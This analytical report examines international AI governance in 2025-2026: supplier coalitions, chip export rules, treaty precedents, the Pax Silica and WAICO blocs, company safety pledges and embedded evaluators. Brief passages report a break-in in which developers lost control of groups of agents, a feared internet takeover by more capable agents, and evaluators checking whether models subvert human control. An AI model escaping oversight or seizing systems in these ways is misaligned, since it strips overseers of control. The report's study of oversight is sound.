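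The threat works differently against China and the United States. China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the coalition has little left to withhold at the high end of the market. It could offer to relax the restrictions if China accepted limits on training, though the United States would almost certainly object. To threaten the United States, the coalition would have to impose new restrictions on an ally.

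The suppliers would need to act together, or at least not fill the gap when one of them stopped selling. They have not come close to doing so. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September call, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. The Netherlands also signed the Paris text, and Japan may have. Neither text mentions chips or chipmaking equipment.

The pressure would also have to work before the leaders could replace what they had lost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. A threat also becomes less effective once the other side starts preparing for it. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, and South Korean companies responded by finding other suppliers and developing their own materials.

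How quickly the pressure works depends on which input the coalition withholds. If Taiwan stopped delivering finished chips, American developers would notice within months. If the Netherlands stopped delivering lithography machines, existing factories would keep producing chips, and the shortage would build up over years. Neither measure would disable the chips developers already have. So withholding inputs can slow the growth of training runs, but it can't enforce a cap below the size developers have already reached.

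The most doubtful condition is that the suppliers could withstand retaliation. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California, so the United States could stop production. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan can hardly threaten the country that sells it most of its weapons.

The Netherlands has already faced retaliation from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China, and car manufacturers in several countries began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. A larger coalition could share such losses, for instance by compensating whichever member suffered most, but its members would need to agree on this before a dispute began.

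These difficulties make input controls a poor first step. Input controls would also make the coalition more like a club that penalises outsiders. They might be more useful later, to keep new countries from building frontier models outside an agreement that the United States had already joined.

### Shame, landmines and nuclear weapons

The remaining approach is to make refusal politically damaging. This depends on a rule clear enough for everyone to see who is refusing, an audience whose opinion the leaders care about, and the leaders' ability to do without whatever the rule forbids. Two disarmament treaties negotiated without the support of the United States, Russia or China had very different results.

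In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States joined the final negotiations in 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. That December, 122 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, signed the Ottawa Convention, which forbids them to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

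Some states outside the treaty changed their conduct too. The United States has not produced anti-personnel mines since 1997, and it barely used them for decades afterwards. China says it stopped exporting them in the 1990s. Open trade in the mines nearly disappeared, partly because so many former customers had joined the treaty.

The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint. Congress had banned American exports in 1992, five years before the signing, and a campaign led by charities and mine victims was also pressing governments inside and outside the treaty. The restraint was weakest in the wars where mines seemed most useful. Russia has laid them across Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 President Biden agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.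 Finland, Estonia and Latvia all signed the September call on AI.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has changed much less. It came out of the conference that the UN General Assembly called in 2016, took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, cast the only vote against the text. On the day the treaty was adopted, Britain, France and the United States said they did not intend ever to become parties.

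They have since acted in line with what they said. All nine nuclear-armed states have been modernising their arsenals, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Supporters of the treaty can point to some effect on investors, though this didn't remove any warheads. The Dutch government had voted against the treaty, but in 2018 the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, decided to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons and mentioned the treaty as one sign that attitudes had changed.

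The Ottawa Convention had two advantages that the nuclear treaty lacked. Rich armies could replace landmines with other weapons fairly cheaply, whereas governments that rely on nuclear weapons think nothing else can do the same job. Also, many of the states that signed in Ottawa had mines to give up, so their compliance saved lives whether or not the United States joined, while the parties to the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up.

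Shaming the United States and China is more likely to get them to accept mandatory testing than to accept a cap on training. Testing looks more like the landmine ban, since a developer can submit to tests and still sell its model. A cap looks more like the nuclear ban, because frontier AI is central to both countries' economic and military plans and they would have no easy substitute for it.

The aim of persuading the United States and China also favours a broad coalition, even if some of its members have no AI industry. Trump has shown little concern about criticism from foreign leaders, but Democrats in Congress could use the September call to argue that the United States is out of step with its allies. China has presented itself as a champion of developing countries in AI governance, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, so it might find a refusal harder to explain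 to Kenya and South Africa than to Norway.

### Do the members have anything to restrain?

Critics can object that these coalitions bind the countries with the least frontier AI development to restrain. No country that signed in September or November has a developer whose models match the best American ones. If all of them banned large training runs, OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese companies could continue theirs at home. The members might even fall further behind, because they would be burdening their own smaller developers while the leaders advanced. Global News reports that Canada plans to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, so it has a financial interest in avoiding overly strict rules.

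The usual reply is that even if the members don't train the best models, they have customers, chip machinery and data centre sites that the leaders need. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. If the members required declarations and inspections at every large data centre on their territory, American and Chinese companies would have to comply when they trained there, and a later agreement between the United States and China would have fewer gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also signed the Paris Declaration, so it covers some of the companies that matter most even though their government refused to sign.

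This reply describes what the members could do, but so far they have promised to cooperate and to explore, and the companies can fulfil most of their commitments on their own terms. The objection is right about the texts of 2026, but it would be wrong about a coalition that started by regulating its own data centres, as the members of the Ottawa Convention started with their own mines. That would take national laws, and developers might build elsewhere in response. The host countries could reduce this risk by adopting the rule at the same time, with a minimum participation clause that covered the main hosts.

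A coalition can also prepare a text for a time when the United States and China are more willing. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. If an accident or a change of policy made the United States and China want rules quickly, they could start from standards that other governments had already tried out. They would probably rewrite the parts they disliked, and the smaller states would have to decide how much to give up for the two countries' signatures.

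## Do exclusive blocs help or hinder a wider agreement?

An exclusive bloc chooses its members and keeps certain benefits for them, such as chips or tariff-free trade. It can help a wider agreement by putting outsiders at a disadvantage, provided that they can end that disadvantage by accepting the agreement's rules. The AI blocs of 2025 and 2026 don't yet offer outsiders this option.

### How a bloc changes an outsider's choice

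Suppose a country would lose 10 by accepting a limit on its training runs, but values the safety it would gain from its own restraint at 4. The table uses these invented numbers to show what the country would gain or lose by accepting the limit.

| What the bloc does | Net gain from accepting the limit |
|---|---|
| No bloc exists | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Members get chips worth 3 | 4 + 3 − 10 = −3 |
| Members get the chips, and non-members pay a penalty of 5 | 4 + 3 + 5 − 10 = 2 |
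| The same, but retaliation makes the members halve the penalty | 4 + 3 + 2.5 − 10 = −0.5 |
| The bloc penalises the country whether or not it accepts the limit | 4 − 10 = −6 |

The country accepts the limit only in the third case. In the last case it faces the penalty whatever it does, so the penalty gives it no reason to limit its training. It instead has a reason to make its own chips, or to hurt the members until they relent.

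The economist William Nordhaus made a similar argument for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price at home and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Any country could join by adopting the price, so the club is, strictly speaking, an open coalition that penalises outsiders rather than an exclusive bloc.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived, because each region preferred to let the others cut their emissions. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for very high participation. At $100, participation was far lower even with a 10% tariff, because the cost of joining had grown much faster than the cost of staying out. A duty to test AI models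 resembles the low carbon price, and a training cap resembles the high one, so penalties that persuade countries to accept testing might not persuade them to accept a cap.

Nordhaus also assumed the targets of the tariff would not retaliate. He proposed changing international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation against it. No law forbids retaliation against a country that withholds AI chips. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China responded in October by announcing sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, an outcome similar to the one in the fourth row of the table.

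### The ozone treaty and the nuclear suppliers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to have used trade restrictions in this way. From 1990 its members could not import the chemicals from non-members. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and buying certain products containing the chemicals from them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty exempted any non-member that could show with data that it was keeping to the limits, so the restrictions depended on what a country did about the chemicals rather than on whether it had signed.

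South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. People who study the treaty often cite South Korea as a country the restrictions brought in. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the parties had tightened the treaty several times by amendment.

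Several other factors helped the trade restrictions work, however. The United States and the European Community, which made most of the chemicals, had accepted limits on themselves before they restricted anyone else's trade. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to pay for their transition through a fund. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that they hoped to sell. An AI developer that accepted a training cap would have no substitute to sell, and nobody has offered to compensate it.

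The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a much smaller group. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting privately in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They included the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The guidelines they published in 1978 required buyers of listed nuclear items to accept inspections of them and promise not to use them for explosives.

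The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004, so a small club's rules can spread even to a power that had no part in writing them. But many developing countries resented the group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, and they complained that a few rich countries were restricting it under rules agreed without them.

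In 2008, at American urging, the group also made an exception for a friendly state by allowing nuclear trade with India, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India applied for membership in 2016, but the group decides by consensus and China has opposed admitting a country outside the treaty. India, the target of the original rules, has still gained most of the benefits without meeting the usual condition. A chip bloc that let friendly states skip safety testing would also struggle to persuade others that its rules were about safety.

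The suppliers' group included the main rival, the Soviet Union, from the beginning, an advantage that an American-led AI bloc lacks. Because Moscow had helped write the guidelines, it could hardly describe them as an American plan to hold back Soviet industry.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, Latin for "the peace of silicon", is an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. It began in Washington in December 2025. Sources disagree on how many countries signed. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, lists seven: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. VOA (2026) leaves out Britain. The South Korean broadcaster KBS, in *Pax Silica*, also reports seven signatories and adds that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign.

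Governments also disagree about the group's purpose. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any country, VOA reports. KBS describes an American plan to counter China with the help of allies. Some commentators in India called the group a club whose members could block outsiders' access to chip supplies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

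Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined in early 2026, and the State Department announced nine more parties at a summit on 25 June (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The EU joined the same day (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to ITIF, the group had 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries had signed a separate "AI Opportunity Statement".

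On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. The ten were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. If all four signed, the declaration would cover the main makers of chipmaking equipment and much of the world's advanced chip production outside Taiwan.

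The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, says that the signatories share an interest in protecting two things. The first is sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, communications networks and power. It also promises working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

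- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. That period would end around May 2027.

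The San Francisco Declaration doesn't require anyone to test a model, declare a training run or limit compute. Its definition of sensitive technology mentions the risks of "misuse", though, and the group on security and resilience could take up testing if its members wanted to. At the retreat, WAM reports, an Emirati minister discussed the security of AI models with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Protecting models from theft would help a training agreement, because a country that can steal a finished model doesn't need to train one, but even a well-guarded model can be dangerous.

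The group on "pro-innovation" policy might work against mandatory testing, since governments tend to use that phrase when they want lighter regulation. The separate statement that 35 countries signed may also favor lighter regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* covers what seems to be the same statement and describes it as a declaration on regulatory policy. Yet Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates also signed the September call for mandatory testing. They evidently see no conflict between the two, and they could propose that the working group on security adopt the testing language from that call.

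### The chip rule of November 2026

The day after the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department published its rule against Chinese use of American chips in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. Earlier rules mainly covered where the chips went, and the new one also covers who uses them.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 750 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for all training, and about five months to reach the EU's threshold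 of 10^25. So without a licence, Chinese companies could still do moderately large training runs in rented data centres, but the largest ones would be very slow.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a job across connected buildings. It also covers a customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre's operator refuses to identify its customers, the supplier has to assume the worst about them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes.

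The rule requires a licence based on where a company is headquartered. How a Chinese company uses the chips makes little difference, though the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. A Chinese developer that submitted every model to independent testing would need the same licence as one that tested nothing. This resembles the last row of the table, in which the country is penalised whether or not it accepts the limit.

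The rule also gives members of the bloc little special treatment. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday, and on Monday it was on the list of five countries that now need licences for advanced American chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, and that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval. Both countries had also signed on Sunday. A government deciding whether to join Pax Silica would notice that membership had not protected these three, though Washington may have good reasons to worry about smuggling through friendly countries.

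The same rule formally cancelled President Biden's "AI Diffusion" regulations, which the government had never enforced. Those regulations included an export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. American export law therefore became stricter about who can rent chips, but it no longer had any rule based on how much compute was used to train a model.

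### China's response and its own organisation

Beijing objected to both the bloc and the rule. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's paraphrase. Another spokesperson called the chip rule economic coercion (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). The San Francisco Declaration also promises to resist "economic coercion", so each side now uses the term for the other's conduct. Besides threatening countermeasures, the commerce ministry asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

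China had already set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) reports that for a year no country formally announced it would join. Then 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, but no major Western democracy.

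WAICO is based in Shanghai and is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no duty to test models or report training runs.

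The organisation attracts members with help rather than penalties. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and China announced cooperation centres for several regional groups. Countries give up very little by joining, so the 29 signatures aren't evidence that any signatory would accept limits on AI. The same is true of most signatures on Pax Silica's declarations.

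The two blocs compete for some of the same governments, and the chip rule may have made China's offer more attractive. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries the rule added to the licensing list, are founding members of WAICO. But Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the September call for mandatory testing, so they could present it to China without appearing to speak for the United States.

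### Leverage or containment?

Supporters of exclusive blocs argue that someone must create leverage and common rules before a wider agreement is possible. On this view, China has little reason to accept inspections or limits while it can get chips without them. The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on similar pressure. If the supporters are right, we would expect other countries to join the bloc for its benefits, members to agree on rules for AI development, and China to offer concessions on safety in return for relief from the bloc's restrictions.

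So far only the first of these has clearly happened. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months. Its members have begun to agree on which technologies to protect, and that agreement could later help them enforce a training limit. They have not begun to agree on how anyone should develop AI. China has made concessions since the chip rule, such as extending its pause on export curbs for critical minerals, but it made them as part of a trade bargain.

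The United States has not used its chips as leverage for safety either. In the week it launched Pax Silica, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, then began to consider such sales case by case, subject to security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). By November the government was restricting Chinese access again. A Chinese official would struggle to see from those two decisions what China could do about AI safety to get more chips.

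Critics of exclusive blocs think the blocs convince the excluded power that talk of safety is a cover for containment. If so, China would be expected to build rival institutions, replace American technology and lose interest in safety talks whenever Washington adds restrictions. The first two have happened, but the blocs are not the only cause. China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, and it was trying to make its own advanced chips well before that. According to aicentral, Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to work without American semiconductors at the July conference.

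The critics' third prediction failed its first test. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days after the San Francisco signing and three days after the chip rule, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Beijing may just have wanted to protect its relationship with Trump, whom Chinese officials apparently consider more accommodating than the rest of his administration. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting friendly but told NDTV that it would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China. VOA reports that the incident channel agreed in September was still not working in mid-November. The delay might be due to distrust or to ordinary bureaucracy.

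Shenzhen was an easy test, because neither a warning channel nor a general promise of human control requires China to reveal where its companies train their models. A training cap would require that disclosure. Suppose China declared that one of its developers was renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia for a large run. Under the November rule, American officials could use the declaration to find the data centre and cut off its supply. China would therefore have a reason to hide the run even if it intended to obey the cap. This makes the critics' case much stronger for declarations and inspections than for the modest cooperation the two governments have attempted so far.

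The parties to an agreement could reduce this problem by promising not to use declared information to enforce export controls. China might doubt the promise, and Congress might reject it. A more attractive bargain would let Chinese companies rent more chips if they declared their runs and accepted testing. BIS already reviews licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it could in principle make testing a condition of approval. The data centres' new customer records would also help to check that a company had declared all its runs.

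The bloc's members might have to push for such a bargain, because some are also uneasy about the present policy. France and the Netherlands oppose a bill in Congress that would further restrict sales of ASML's machines to China. In December, ASML and seven other European companies announced a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The companies also want lighter European regulation, so depending less on Washington would not necessarily lead to stricter safety rules.

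BIS is accepting comments on the chip rule until 19 January 2027. An allied government could submit one proposing easier licences for any company, Chinese or not, that submits its models to independent tests. Washington would find it awkward to demand such tests of China alone, however, because Congress has passed no law requiring them of American developers.

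## Can AI developers move before governments do?

AI developers can open themselves to outside scrutiny before any government requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outsiders test their models, and in the autumn of 2026 they began to embed evaluators inside their companies. Slowing AI development is much harder, because a company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow together may break competition law.

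### Four kinds of pledge

A unilateral pledge binds a company whatever its rivals do. The company can act at once but bears the whole burden. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

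A conditional pledge takes effect only if rivals make the same commitment. A company gives up nothing until then, but every company can wait for the others. With a matched pledge, a rival copies a promise that the first company has already made. The first company is no longer alone, but it doesn't control the terms of the copy, which may be weaker. In a joint agreement, the companies negotiate common terms and accept them together. Nobody has to go first, but each company risks that the others will cheat.

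Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each value a slowdown by either of them at 3, because it makes a disaster less likely. A developer that slows alone loses 8 in business, and its rival gains 6. If both slow, each loses only 2.

| What the two developers do | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first slows | 3 − 8 = −5 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
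| Both slow | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 |

If the first developer pledges unilaterally to slow down, the second does better by carrying on (9) than by slowing too (4). If the first pledges to slow only if the second does, the second gets 4 by slowing and 0 by carrying on, so it should slow. This works only if each can quickly see what the other is doing. Otherwise the second can pretend to slow and get 9 until it is caught.

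A company that adopts a safety practice before its rivals can make up for some of its losses through a good reputation. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

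### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included the main American developers and a Chinese one, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a policy by February 2025 defining the limits beyond which it would consider risks intolerable and explaining how it would stay within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Each company set its own limits, so their obligations differed even though they signed the same text.

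The companies only partly kept their promise to publish. About a dozen of the 20 had a policy by December 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, surveyed what the policies had in common. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of having broken the commitments months earlier, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without full details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

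In 2023, before the Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it revised that policy to say it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which made no exception for close competition. It also suggests that other companies and governments should put little weight on one company's promise to stop, since the company can withdraw it just as stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

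### Amodei's three steps and OpenAI's answer

Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that the industry improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that developers could lose control of large groups of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

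Amodei's first step was for each developer to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and Anthropic committed to this alone. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it. He said the steps need not come strictly in order, but he called the evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down. In the example above, the evaluators would stop the second developer from pretending.

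Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, implying that companies could make such decisions separately.

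### Have the evaluators arrived?

The evaluators have started work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, on very different terms. They first had to negotiate over what they could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work.

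OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table's entries for Anthropic draw on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Those for OpenAI draw on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the assessors' announcements.

| Developer and evaluator | The work | Main limits |
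|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff assess risks, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI approves which employees they can interview |
| OpenAI: METR | Staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
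| OpenAI: Transluce | Staff spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Researchers monitor training runs and help correct faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them in public. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential to the pilot.

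OpenAI has matched Anthropic's pledge more in name than in substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

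Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker than the one with METR. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

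### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

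- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also promise to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide how much to disclose. The four layers also don't include a limit on training or a duty to stop, so the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. That probably made it easier for Zuckerberg to sign, since he could accept auditors without agreeing to a slowdown.

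Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that publicly claims to have controls it lacks could still face legal action for misleading customers or investors. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord's text says governments might later turn its measures into law.

The clearest follow-up so far has come from the two companies that had promised evaluators before the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. A vague joint text can be easier for a company to meet than its own earlier promise.

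### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Amodei calls some forms of his second step "legally challenging".

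Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, although the society said price competition would endanger the public. Companies have also used cooperation to delay safety measures. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing to stop.

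The four kinds of pledge carry different legal risks, and a joint agreement to slow down carries the most. Anthropic's delay is safe if Anthropic decided on it alone. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators doesn't restrict anyone's output. A conditional pledge is riskier, because a public offer to slow down if rivals do can look like an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to signal to its only rival that it would raise prices if the rival cooperated.

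Trump's signature on the accord doesn't remove the antitrust problem. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval of oil companies' plan to support prices did not give the companies immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps with joint research and standards, because it makes courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harms and can limit damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers existing protections like these only partial.

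The simplest solution could be for a government to set the speed limit itself. Each company would then obey the law without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law. Alternatively, Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, perhaps on condition that officials attended the meetings, the terms were public and the exemption expired after a few years. The Justice Department could also announce in advance that it did not intend to sue, but state governments and private plaintiffs could still do so.

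An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers elsewhere. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Developers that agreed to slow down under an American exemption could face a similar case in the EU unless it also accepted the agreement.

Critics distrust the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect companies like Anthropic from newcomers that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is usually the one more willing to pause. These are good reasons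 not to let the leaders set the pace of development, though they don't show that the danger is invented. A law could apply only to the largest training runs, which would spare most small companies.

### Do pledges prepare the ground for treaties?

Company pledges have already led to law once. A few developers started publishing safety policies in 2023, and the practice spread through the Seoul commitments. In 2025, California's SB 53 required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow such a policy. Because several companies were already doing this, developers could hardly argue that the requirement was unworkable.

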